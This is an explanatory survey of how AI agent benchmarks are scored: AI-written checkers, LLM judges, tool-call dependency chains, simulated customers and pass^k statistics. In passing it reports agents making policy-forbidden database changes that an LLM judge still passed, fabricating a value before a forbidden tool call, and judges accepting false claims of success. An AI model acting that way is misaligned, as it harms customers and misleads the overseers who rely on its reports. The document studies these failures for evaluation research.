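New tasks would be much cheaper to produce if language models wrote the checkers. *VerifierBench*, by Yin and colleagues, tests how well they do this. A model gets a task and its environment, but no solution, and writes a program that must accept correct solutions and reject wrong ones. The benchmark has 222 tasks, including some from BFCL, τ²-bench and AppWorld, and 4,993 hidden solutions for the programs to classify.

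Before testing any models, Yin and colleagues screened the official checkers and dropped 45 of the original 267 tasks. Most of the faults were in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, where the software counted skipped tests as passed. The only tool-calling tasks they dropped were the five of 50 from BFCL that had faulty answer keys. They kept all 32 of their τ²-bench tasks, although Zhang and colleagues found weaknesses in 57 of 146. The 32 were probably among the sounder ones. The two papers share three authors, so they don't check each other independently.

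The 19 models wrote checkers that rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the correct ones. The checkers did best on single tool calls, where they accepted 79.2% of correct solutions on average. On tasks that depend on the final state, they accepted 27.7%.

Most of the false fails came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker that allowed only the tools on a list, and the list omitted a harmless look-up of the customer's past disputes. All nine correct solutions used that look-up, so all nine failed. The model had tested the checker on its own solution, which didn't use the look-up, but that solution never passed either. Yin and colleagues recommend testing a new checker on at least one complete correct solution, then on other solutions that the task allows.

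Zhang and colleagues found that the checkers models wrote for them also tended to reject good runs, so a developer who generates tasks and checkers automatically should expect to lose many good runs. The official checkers they examined more often accepted bad runs.

### Comparing a judge with a final-state check

The studies above test different checkers on different tasks, but *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares two checkers on the same 2,160 runs of τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. One is the official check, and the other is a judge that reads the conversation. When the judge graded the runs twice, it gave the same verdict on 98.2% of them, but it agreed with the official check on only 56.2%.

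The official check can be wrong too, so the 56.2% isn't the judge's accuracy. Two annotators therefore labelled 120 of the runs by hand. In 11 of these, the agent changed the database when the policy forbade any change, for instance by cancelling a reservation the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed 10 or all 11 of these runs, depending on how much information it received. In the example Im describes, the conversation ended politely and the customer got what he wanted, so nothing in it looked like a failure.

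A stronger judge passed six of the 11 incorrect runs. When given the policy document as well, it failed all 11, but also most of the correct runs. Eleven runs are too few to estimate error rates precisely, but the results show that a judge is a poor choice as the only safeguard against forbidden changes.

A very simple program caught all 11 by checking only whether the task calls for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. The comparison with the judge isn't fair, because the program gets the answer to the first question from the benchmark's answer key, which the judge doesn't see and a real airline wouldn't have. The program would also accept any change in a task that calls for one, including a refund to the wrong customer.

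The official check can miss policy violations on the airline tasks. Im cites a study by Rabinovich and colleagues (2026) in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final state was correct.

### Typical errors of each type of checker

| Checker | Typical false fails | Typical false passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison with annotated calls | equivalent arguments or another valid route | a call that matches a faulty answer key |
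| Final-state check | faulty answer keys, missing strings, irrelevant differences in the state | doing nothing when no change is needed, near-misses, broken rules that leave no trace |
| Judge of the whole trajectory | criteria that are stricter than the request | false claims of success, forbidden actions in a polite conversation |
| Judge of separate claims | correct paraphrases | answers from memory, false statements outside the listed claims |

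Whether false passes or false fails matter more depends on the agent. A strong agent completes most tasks correctly, so the checker has more chances to fail a correct run than to pass a wrong one. As models improve, false fails will therefore make up a growing share of the errors and limit the scores agents can reach. An agent that solved every airline task perfectly would still fail the tasks with a wrong answer key.

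Program errors and judge errors also need different remedies. A program makes the same mistake each time it grades the same run, so running the benchmark again won't reveal it, but one correction to the answer key fixes it for every future agent. A judge's random errors partly average out over many tasks and repeated gradings, but its leniency doesn't. Im's judge shows that a high rate of repeated verdicts isn't evidence that a judge is free of leniency. Measuring leniency requires a sample of runs graded by people, ideally from the agents that the benchmark will compare.

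## Tasks that need several dependent tool calls

A tool call depends on another if it needs a value that the earlier call returned. In the keyboard exchange from τ-bench, the agent opens the order to find the keyboard's product number, uses this number to list the available versions, and then puts one version's item number into the exchange call. The agent also looks up the customer's account because the policy requires it, but the tools would accept the other calls without this lookup. The run therefore has four calls, and its longest chain of dependent calls has three.

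*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* represents a task as a graph, with an arrow from each call to any call that uses its output. One of its examples has four calls:

```
c1 ──┐
     ├──> c3 ──> c4
c2 ──┘
```

For example, calls c1 and c2 might find the coordinates of two cities, c3 the distance between them, and c4 the price of sending a parcel that far. The agent can make c1 and c2 in parallel because neither needs the other's result. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines dependency depth as the length of the longest chain of dependent calls, which is three here.

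A task can also need many calls that don't depend on each other. An agent that looks up the weather in ten cities makes ten calls, but the depth is only one, and a mistake about one city doesn't affect the other nine. In a chain of ten dependent calls, a wrong value from the first call can make all the later calls wrong.

### Depth and the number of calls

Deeper tasks usually also need more calls, so it is hard to tell which of the two makes them difficult. In *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025) generate artificial tasks in which they can set depth and number of calls separately. Each function has a meaningless name such as `func_yep` and returns a three-digit number. To find one target number, the agent must work out from the types in the schemas which functions' outputs are inputs to other functions. A function returns the right number only if all its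 inputs are right; otherwise it returns a random number and no error message. The agent can make at most twice as many calls as the task needs.

On tasks that required ten calls, GPT-5 succeeded nearly 90% of the time when nine of the calls fed directly into the tenth, but less than 30% of the time when the longest chain had between four and eight links. Depth therefore made these tasks much harder even with the number of calls fixed. GPT-5's success rate rose slightly on the deepest tasks, where the calls form almost a single line, which suggests that branching adds some difficulty too. *NESTFUL* (2024), an earlier benchmark of nested calls, similarly found that models handled one call feeding another fairly well but did much worse when two calls fed a third.

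In 79.6% of its faulty calls, GPT-5 used a value it hadn't obtained yet. When Maekawa and colleagues made every function repeat all the values found so far, GPT-5's success rate on five-call tasks with distractors rose from 62.5% to 81.3%, even though the agent got no new information. In *CostBench* (2025), the most common type of failed call was also one made before its inputs existed.

By contrast, *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (2026) reports that its models made far fewer errors with values from earlier calls than with values they had to take from the user's request, and that they failed mostly by stopping early after a wrong argument. The two findings are compatible because Maekawa and colleagues' agents get their starting values as a list, so they have no request to misread. Real tools also have informative names and often return errors,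 so the artificial tasks probably exaggerate how much depth matters in practice.

### The arithmetic of compounding errors

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and its steps are independent, it gets all of t steps right with probability pᵗ. At 95% per step, ten steps succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. The same formula gives these figures:

| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | Length at which success falls below 50% |
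| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 69 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the formula to argue that small gains in per-step success matter more than they appear to. An agent that improves from 95% to 99% per step can do tasks about five times as long. The formula assumes, as the paper notes, that every step has the same independent chance of success and that the agent never corrects a mistake, but neither is true of real agents.

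#### Recovery

Many of the BFCL turns that Agarwal and colleagues marked as correct included a failed call that the model then corrected. If an agent with 95% accuracy per step noticed and repaired half of its errors, its effective accuracy would be 97.5%, and it would complete ten steps 78% of the time instead of 60%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compares failed runs by an older GPT-4 model with those of a later model and finds that the later model was much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them.

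An agent can recover more easily if the tool reports the problem. The τ-bench shop returns an error when an order has the wrong status, whereas Maekawa and colleagues' functions return a plausible wrong number. Even with error messages, agents don't always recover. In *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), runs with more tool-call errors succeeded less often for most models, though hard tasks may cause both the errors and the failures. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), which tests agents with unreliable tools, finds that effective agents recovered by using new observations to revise their reasoning, and that making more calls wasn't enough.

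#### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns and edited the chat history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This happened even with very large models, but not with Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. The effect may therefore matter less for current agents, most of which also reason before answering.

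Noorain and colleagues measured something similar with tool calls. At a depth of six, Llama 3.1 8B got 57% of calls right when the earlier calls in its history were correct, but only 18% when it had to continue from its own earlier calls. Most of this gap comes from the scoring. Their checker compared each call with a fixed reference, so an agent with a wrong value could almost never get back to the expected numbers, even if it continued sensibly, and none of 580 such steps led back to the reference.

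They then rescored the same runs by checking whether each call was right given the value the agent actually had. By this measure, an earlier error reduced accuracy by about 15% for Llama and 32% for a second small model, with wide margins of error. A benchmark that compares every call with a fixed reference therefore can't measure how well agents recover from errors in tasks like these.

#### Why success rates by length can mislead

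Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent never fails on half of the tasks and gets 90% of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 95%, but it completes 67% of ten-step tasks and 56% of twenty-step tasks, compared with the formula's 60% and 36%. The risk of failure per step seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each task.

Ord (2025) suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would need, which would give every agent a half-life. He withdrew the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because newer analyses showed the rate falling as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the curves behind those analyses, even if the risk of failure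 stays constant or rises within each task.

Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. The model Qwen3-8B worked through 100 chains of simple arithmetic eight times each. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the same steps began a 48-step task. A follow-up experiment traced most of the difference to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The arithmetic involved no tools, but the result gives developers good reason to test agents on long tasks directly instead of raising their accuracy on short tasks to the tenth power.

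### Milestones and forbidden events in ToolSandbox

A final-state check avoids trajectory lock-in, but unlike a comparison with annotated calls, it doesn't show where a failed run went wrong. *TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2025) combines features of both methods. For each task, two experts at Apple defined milestones, which are events that must happen during the run, and put them in a partial order, which means that one milestone has to come before another only if the later one depends on it.

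In one task, the user wants to send a text message, but the phone's cellular service is off. The task has four milestones:

```
M1: cellular service is on ───────┐
                                  ├──> M3: agent calls      ──> M4: message is
M2: agent looks up the contact ───┘        send_message             in the database
```

M3 depends on M2 in the usual way, because the agent needs the phone number that the search returns. M3 also depends on M1, but through the phone's state rather than a returned value, because `send_message` fails until M1 has turned on the service. The schemas don't have to mention this, so the agent may learn of it only from an error.

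The four events could happen in 24 orders, but the graph allows only two, which differ in whether M1 or M2 comes first. Extra calls are also allowed. In the published run, the agent finds the contact, tries to send the message, gets a connection error, turns on the service and tries again. The checker can match M3 to the second attempt, so the failed one does not lower the score.

Each milestone has a similarity measure from 0 to 1, so the message text can differ slightly from the expected text, but the phone number must match exactly. The checker tries every way to match milestones to moments in the run without breaking the partial order, and keeps the highest average similarity. An agent that gave up after the connection error would have reached M2 and M3 and would probably score about 0.5, while τ-bench would give the same run a 0.

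Lu and colleagues also define minefields, which are events that must not happen. The final score is

score = (best milestone average) × (1 if the run hits no minefield, otherwise 0).

One task requires the current time, but the agent has no tool that provides it, so any call to the tool that calculates time differences is a minefield. GPT-4 made up a time, called the tool and scored 0. Weak models can do well on such tasks by rarely calling tools, which is the same problem τ-bench has with its empty agent. A small Mistral model averaged 76.8% on these tasks, while GPT-4o averaged 42.0%.

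ToolSandbox has 1,032 tasks and 34 tools. In its 2024 results, GPT-4 averaged 69.2% and Claude 3 Opus 74.5% on tasks where one tool depends on a state that another must change, well below the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo (82.6%) and Claude 3 Sonnet (84.5%). The larger models more often made dependent calls in parallel, for example by trying to send a message and turn on the service it needs at the same time. These models are long out of date, but the mistake shows why a benchmark should include both dependent and independent calls. An agent that always makes one call at a time would avoid this mistake but waste time on independent calls.

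### DynamicMCPBench

Lu and colleagues found that writing milestones takes many attempts and a deep knowledge of the tools, which makes it hard to add more tasks. In July 2026, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, presented a way to automate the work. Their software builds tasks from successful runs on real MCP servers:

1. A language model reads the tool schemas of one or more servers and invents a goal that a user might have.
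2. An explorer agent pursues the goal on the live servers, while the harness records its calls and the responses.
3. If the agent succeeds, a model from a different family turns the recording into a task. It writes a request that names no tools, and lists the required effects, any interchangeable tools, the forbidden actions and a partial order.
4. A program scores the recorded run against the new task, and discards the task if the run itself misses a required effect.

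The result was 1,845 tasks on 121 servers, with an average chain length of 5.2. Most tasks (88%) only read live data, and the 12% that change something run in a sandbox.

#### A task about three companies

In a published example, the user wants to compare the financial health and recent performance of Apple, Microsoft and Google. The request lists the latest ticker information, the most recent quarterly earnings and one year of price history. The task has six conditions:

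| Required effect | Tools that count | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ticker information | `get_tickers_info` | covers all three companies |
| Earnings | `get_earnings` | quarterly |
| Price history | `download` or `get_price_history` | one year |
| Balance sheet | `get_financials` | yearly |
| Income statement | `get_financials` | yearly |
| Final message | any | contains strings such as "Apple" and "earnings" |

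The agent can produce these effects in any order. Kamiński and colleagues write that they never grade the final answer, but the last condition checks its wording, much like the string check in τ-bench, so an agent that wrote "profits" instead of "earnings" might fail.

The conditions also reflect the recorded run more than the request. They require yearly balance sheets and income statements, which the user doesn't ask for, so an agent that fetched only the three listed items would fail. But the earnings condition seems too loose, because a single call for Apple would satisfy it as written.

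Kamiński and colleagues checked 100 tasks by hand and judged 95 of them valid as written. They found that 261 of 264 required tool effects were necessary and came from a successful call. However, they had built the benchmark and knew what they were checking. Their own example suggests a stricter reader would object to more tasks.

#### Scoring on replay

As in *Firefly*, the harness replays recorded responses instead of calling the live servers, whose responses often change. When Kamiński and colleagues repeated 246 of the recorded runs on the live servers, only 33% of the 938 completed calls returned the same result as before. Almost all the others still worked but returned something different.

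In DynamicMCPBench, a program returns the stored response if a call's arguments are similar enough to the recorded ones, and otherwise returns an error. The benchmark's main weakness is therefore that an agent fails if it takes a valid path that isn't in the recorded run.

This limits the value of the interchangeable tools. Only 15.5% of the required tool effects list more than one tool. Even in the example above, where the task accepts both tools, the recorded run used `download`, so an agent that chose `get_price_history` would apparently get an error from the replay. The list also leaves out any equivalent tool that the model didn't identify. Kamiński and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are lower bounds for this reason.

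#### Results

The evaluation covered 24 models and 750 tasks, 50 from each of 15 categories. Each agent gets the tools it needs plus eight distractors, and a task counts as solved only if the agent passes it in all three attempts (pass^3). Scores ranged from 7% for SmolLM3-3B to 51% for Qwen3.7-Max. Of the tasks, 31% were solved by no model and 2% by every model. The evaluation included Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, both small models, but neither company's strongest model, so the top score of 51% doesn't establish the limit of what agents could do in 2026.

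Agents rarely took forbidden actions. In the 8,496 runs where a destructive tool was available, they used it 75 times (0.9%). Chain length made a much larger difference:

| Tools in the chain | Average success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1–2 | 39% |
| 3–4 | 23% |
| 5 or more | 13% |

The success rate falls steeply as chains get longer, but less than it would if every tool call had the same independent chance of success. If the short chains had 1.5 tools on average, their 39% success rate would mean about 53% per tool, and only 11% for a chain of 3.5 tools, compared with the observed 23%. We would expect this slower decline because the results are averaged over easy and hard tasks and over strong and weak models.

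Kamiński and colleagues also ran four models on 150 of the tasks without guaranteeing that the agent had the right tools. A search program looked through a catalogue of 1,168 tools and picked the eight whose descriptions best matched the request. Single-attempt success rates fell by 16 to 23 points. The search found everything the agent needed for only 48% of the tasks, and agents almost never passed the rest. One model also ran with all 1,168 tools visible and lost just 8 points, compared with 20 when it depended on the search, so most of the drop comes from the search program. In API-Bank's planning level, the agent writes its own keywords and can search again after each step. This is a fairer test for dependent calls because the need for a later tool may not be obvious from the request.

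### Whether chain length or faulty scoring causes the decline

Longer tasks have more required effects, so there are more places where the task itself could be wrong. Kamiński and colleagues rechecked the 750 tasks and flagged 104 whose own recorded run doesn't produce all the required effects. These tasks date from before the team enforced that check. Agents passed 11.8% of attempts on them, compared with 55.2% on the other 646 (by a more lenient measure than pass^3). Without the flagged tasks, every model's score rises by about six points and the ranking stays the same.

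Kamiński and colleagues don't report how many of the flagged tasks have long chains, but a rough calculation limits their effect. In the full collection, 29% of tasks have chains of five or more tools. The 750 tasks seem to have the same mix, since it reproduces the models' average score of 28%, so about 214 of them should be long. Suppose that all 104 flagged tasks were among these and that no agent ever passed one. The success rate on the remaining 110 would then be

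0.13 × 214 / 110 ≈ 0.25,

which is still well below the 39% for short chains. The flagged tasks can therefore explain at most about half of the 26-point gap.

A task can pass this check and still fail agents that deserve to pass, because the recorded run always follows its own path. Annotators reviewed all 750 results of the strongest model that Kamiński and colleagues ran on their own hardware. Some results got more than one review, which gave 975 verdicts:

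| | People: pass | People: fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checker: pass | 488 | 26 |
| Checker: fail | 230 | 231 |

The annotators agreed with about 95% of the checker's passes but only half of its fails, and with 74% of its verdicts overall. The paper's abstract cites a chance-corrected agreement of 0.76 as evidence that the scoring is reliable, but this figure measures how well the annotators agreed with one another. According to the table, the checker and the annotators had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.46, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

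The checker failed 32% of the runs that the annotators judged correct. Such false fails probably become more common as chains get longer. If the checker wrongly rejected 5% of the valid ways to produce each effect, it would fail about 23% of correct runs on a task with five effects. The released data include the human verdicts, so researchers could sort them by chain length and measure how much of the decline comes from the scoring.

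Even a real decline wouldn't show that dependence caused it. Kamiński and colleagues describe length as the depth of the dependency chain, but they report that explicit ordering constraints are rare in their tasks. The task comparing the three companies has none, although its recorded run made 11 calls. The fall from 39% to 13% is therefore better evidence that agents struggle to finish long lists of subtasks than that they struggle to pass values from one call to the next. Their failure analysis also supports this interpretation, since the most common problem, at 49%, was that some required values had not appeared by the end of the run.

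## Simulated users and repeated trials

The agent in DynamicMCPBench gets the whole request in one message. A customer who contacts a shop may leave out facts the agent needs, ask for something the policy forbids, or want to hear the details before agreeing. A benchmark can only test how an agent handles these situations if someone plays the customer.

In one τ²-bench script, Ivan Hernandez, a customer, asks when his order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier in it. If he can't, he wants to cancel the whole order, but only if the refund goes to a gift card. The shop policy that Barres and colleagues give the agent has no provision for removing a single item, and refunds go to the original payment method. Unless Ivan paid with a gift card, the agent should explain both rules and leave the order unchanged. If it cancels without mentioning the refund, Ivan loses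 an order he wanted to keep, and none of the shop's tools can restore it.

The policy helps prevent this by requiring the agent to list the details of a change and get a "yes" from the customer before making it. But a "yes" isn't always enough. In a failed run that Yao and colleagues describe, a customer wanted to exchange two items, and the GPT-4o agent exchanged the first as soon as the customer agreed. Only one exchange was allowed per order, so the second item could no longer be exchanged. The customer didn't know about the limit, and the agent should have asked for all the items first.

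### A customer with a hidden script

In the original τ-bench, GPT-4 plays the customer, writing each message from a prompt that contains the script and the conversation so far. The prompt leaves out the agent's tool calls and their results, so GPT-4 has to rely on what the agent reports, as a real customer would. Once the request appears finished, GPT-4 outputs a stop signal, and the harness ends the conversation and runs the checker.

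Yao and colleagues set the customer's temperature (which controls the randomness of a model's output) to 1 and the agent's to 0. The same script therefore leads to a different conversation each time, so researchers can test whether an agent succeeds consistently. Each retail conversation was also cheap in 2024, at about $0.23 for the customer and $0.38 for the agent.

### A customer who also operates tools

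In the shop and airline tasks, the simulated customer can only talk to the agent. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has 30 tools for the phone, half of which can change the phone's settings. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records. It can't see the phone, so it learns what the customer did only from the customer's messages.

This makes the work slower. In the task with John Smith's loose SIM card, the agent asks him to check his connection. The model playing John calls a tool, and the response lists both faults, airplane mode and the SIM card, but John mentions only airplane mode and the missing signal. The agent has him turn off airplane mode, learns that there is still no signal, and has to ask about the SIM card separately. In a second version of the task, the agent operates the phone itself and sees both faults in one response.

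Barres and colleagues used such versions to separate the difficulty of the problem from the difficulty of the conversation. They ran the telecom tasks in three settings:

- Default: the agent has to guide the customer.
- No user: the agent gets a written summary of the problem and controls all the tools, including the phone's.
- Oracle plan: the agent has to guide the customer but receives the full list of calls that solve the problem.

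GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks in the default setting and about 52% without a user. o4-mini scored 25 percentage points higher without a user. So guiding a customer is hard, but GPT-4.1 also failed nearly half the tasks when it worked alone. The oracle plan raised both models' scores, o4-mini's more than GPT-4.1's. In the default setting, both models' scores fell almost to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions.

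The 18-point gap for GPT-4.1 probably overstates the effect of poor communication. Without a simulated user, the agent starts with a summary that includes the condition for success, and it can't fail because of a user's mistake.

Some telecom scripts also describe the customer's personality. The easy customer is a 41-year-old office administrator who listens patiently, and the hard one is a 64-year-old retired librarian who worries that restarting the phone will delete photos of the grandchildren. Agents did better with the administrator, but when the script didn't describe a personality, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse. Leaving out the personality, as many benchmarks do, is therefore not a neutral choice.

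### How often the simulated user makes mistakes

Barres and colleagues had two annotators read each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both roles. The annotators looked for times when the customer broke the script or the general instructions, misused a tool or wrote something unnatural. An error counted as critical if it made the task impossible, for example because the customer asked for something that contradicted the script.

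| Domain | Conversations | Critical errors | Harmless errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 34 (34%) |
| Retail | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) |
| Telecom | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) |

Barres and colleagues credit the phone for the lower error rate in telecom, because the customer can look at its state and doesn't have to work everything out from a script. The drop in total errors, from 20 in retail to 8, supports this. The drop in critical errors from six to three could easily be chance. (The paper also states that there were no critical errors in telecom, which contradicts its own counts.)

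If 12% of retail conversations contain a critical error, even a perfect agent can't average more than 88%. If these errors occur independently, the chance of four conversations in a row without one is 0.88⁴, or about 60%.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) arrived at a similar rate with a different method in *Lost in Simulation*. They read 45 failed retail conversations between a GPT-4o agent and a simulated user, and attributed 40% of the failures to the simulated user alone. With GPT-4o simulating the user, the agent failed about 32% of all retail tasks. If the 40% held for all of these failures, the simulated user alone would have caused about 13% of retail conversations to fail.

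### Changing the model that plays the user

Seshadri and colleagues then kept the GPT-4o agent and changed only the model that played the customer. They ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each:

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate | Standard deviation over three runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
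| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

The agent scored almost 9 points higher without being changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may follow scripts better, but Seshadri and colleagues point out that it is also newer than τ-bench and may have seen the tasks in training. Either way, a developer comparing two agents has to use the same simulated customer for both.

The effect can be much larger when the customer is difficult. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) has 580 tasks in ten domains and gives each customer an emotion, such as frustration or anxiety, and a level of politeness, urgency and trust. The customer can leave if the agent asks too many unnecessary questions, in which case the run fails.

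With Qwen3-235B as the simulated customer, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first at 55.9% and GLM-5.3 second at 51.9%. With GLM-5.2 as the customer, GLM-5.3 came first at 78.6%. Agents may do better with a customer from their own model family, but that can't fully explain the results, because a small Qwen-based agent trained by Singh and colleagues also gained almost 17 points when GLM-5.2 replaced Qwen as the customer.

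These results show that the choice of user model can change both the scores and the ranking. Both models played emotional customers, so the results don't measure how much harder an emotional customer is than a calm one.

Singh and colleagues also looked for mistakes by the simulated user in 6,961 failed runs and confirmed only 124. This would make their simulated customers far more reliable than those in τ²-bench. However, a language model confirmed the mistakes, apparently the same Qwen model that had played the customers, so the human annotations of τ²-bench are stronger evidence.

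### Simulated users compared with people

Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customer with real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people, and its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models in the customer's role, up to 77.8%.

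The simulated customers were easier to serve because they behaved differently. These are the shares of customer messages with certain features:

| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contains a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggests a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

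In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The simulated customer gave a name and zip code in full sentences, mentioned that the order number was missing, and finished in three turns. The human user typed only the name and zip code, hit an authentication error, tried again, answered a question about the order with "I am not sure", and needed eight turns.

Four of the 31 simulators used models trained specifically to imitate users or people. The agent scored lower with these than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor ability to follow a complex script, which seems likely, since some introduced themselves as the customer service agent.

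To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, agent success rates and customer ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 against one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. On 50 tasks, the researchers also told GPT-5-mini to act more like a person by revealing information gradually, varying its tone and showing frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but also much too uncertain, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

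The people also rated the agent afterwards. They said it had succeeded in 70.6% of the runs that τ-bench had failed, and had failed or only partly succeeded in about a third of the runs that τ-bench had passed. The checker may still have been right in some of these cases, because a customer can't see the database and may give a good rating to an agent that books the wrong flight but sounds confident.

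Seshadri and colleagues recruited roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, each of whom did four of 18 retail tasks. To choose the tasks, they ran a GPT-4o agent five times per task with a customer simulated by GPT-4o, then took three tasks at each success level from 0/5 to 5/5. The agent's average success rate with the simulated customer was therefore 50% by design, compared with 45.2% with people in the United States.

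The averages differ only slightly, but the differences are larger when tasks are grouped by how often the agent solved them with the simulated customer. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved with the simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved three times out of five. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that testing with simulated users underestimates agents' success on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderately hard ones.

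The first half of that conclusion needs some caution. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing it five times in a row. If researchers select tasks because the agent failed them five times, some will look easier when retried, whoever plays the customer. With only three tasks at each level, this could explain much of the gap.

The differences between groups are harder to dismiss. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 points, though one of the dialect groups at that age had only 22 members. A benchmark with a single simulated customer can't show that an agent serves some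 groups worse than others.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check the ranking. This is sensible, since simulated users are cheap and developers often only need to know which of two agents is better. But neither study tested whether agents rank in the same order with people as with simulated users, because each tested only one agent with people.

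### Measuring consistency with pass^k

A customer-service agent gets one chance with each customer, and many customers have the same problem. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. Researchers who test coding agents more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That makes sense for code, where a developer can run tests and keep the attempt that works.

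Suppose that an agent attempts each task n times and succeeds c times, with c differing between tasks. Let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimates are

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The first formula counts all the possible groups of k attempts and finds the share in which every attempt succeeded. If an agent solves a task in six of eight attempts, then

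pass^4 = C(6, 4) / C(8, 4) = 15 / 70 ≈ 21%.

If an agent solves a task in six of eight trials, the task contributes only 21% to pass^4, the estimated chance that four attempts all succeed. Its pass@4, the estimated chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, is 100%, because only two trials failed and any group of four must include a success.

The formula avoids a bias in the simpler calculation, 0.75⁴, which gives about 32%. The 75% is an estimate from eight attempts, and raising an uncertain estimate to the fourth power gives a result that is too high on average.

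#### Why the average score isn't enough

It is also wrong to raise a benchmark's average score to the power k. Consider two benchmarks with two tasks each:

| Tasks | Average score | pass^4 | pass@4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent always solves one and never solves the other | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The agent solves each one half the time | 50% | 6% | 94% |

Both cases have the same average, but in the first the agent is perfectly consistent, so pass^k never drops, as with the empty agent on the airline tasks. Pass^4 equals 0.5⁴ only in the second case, where all tasks are equally hard. Real benchmarks fall in between. GPT-4o's average on the original retail tasks was about 61%. If those tasks had all been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61⁸), but it was about 25%, so GPT-4o must have been quite reliable on a sizeable minority of tasks.

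An agent can also be consistently bad. In *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a Princeton leaderboard, an agent with 32.1% accuracy scores 0.69 for consistent outcomes, while one with 72.3% accuracy scores 0.58. For a shop, the average still gives the share of customers who get the right result. The pass^k score also shows whether failures are spread over all kinds of requests or concentrated in a few. If they are concentrated, the shop could send those kinds of requests to human staff.

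Pass^k scores are comparable only if the repeated attempts vary in the same way. Yao and colleagues ran the simulated customer at temperature 1, while Barres and colleagues ran both the customer and the agent at 0, which makes repeated conversations more alike and probably raises pass^k. Singh and colleagues also describe pass^k differently, as the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least k of three trials. For k = 1 that would be pass@3, but their published figures fit the usual formula.

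### How many tasks a reliable score needs

If an agent attempts N tasks once each and its true success rate is p, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N).

At a success rate of 50%, this gives:

| Tasks | Example | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | τ-bench airline | ±14 points |
| 115 | τ-bench retail | ±9 points |
| 580 | τ-Emotion-Bench | ±4 points |
| 1,000 | MCP-Atlas | ±3 points |

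On Princeton's older leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, each entry is a single run of 50 tasks. Two agents tie for first at 56%, and eighth place has 48%, a difference of four tasks. The order of the top eight therefore means very little. Comparing the agents task by task could be more precise, because they all attempt the same tasks, but probably not precise enough to separate them.

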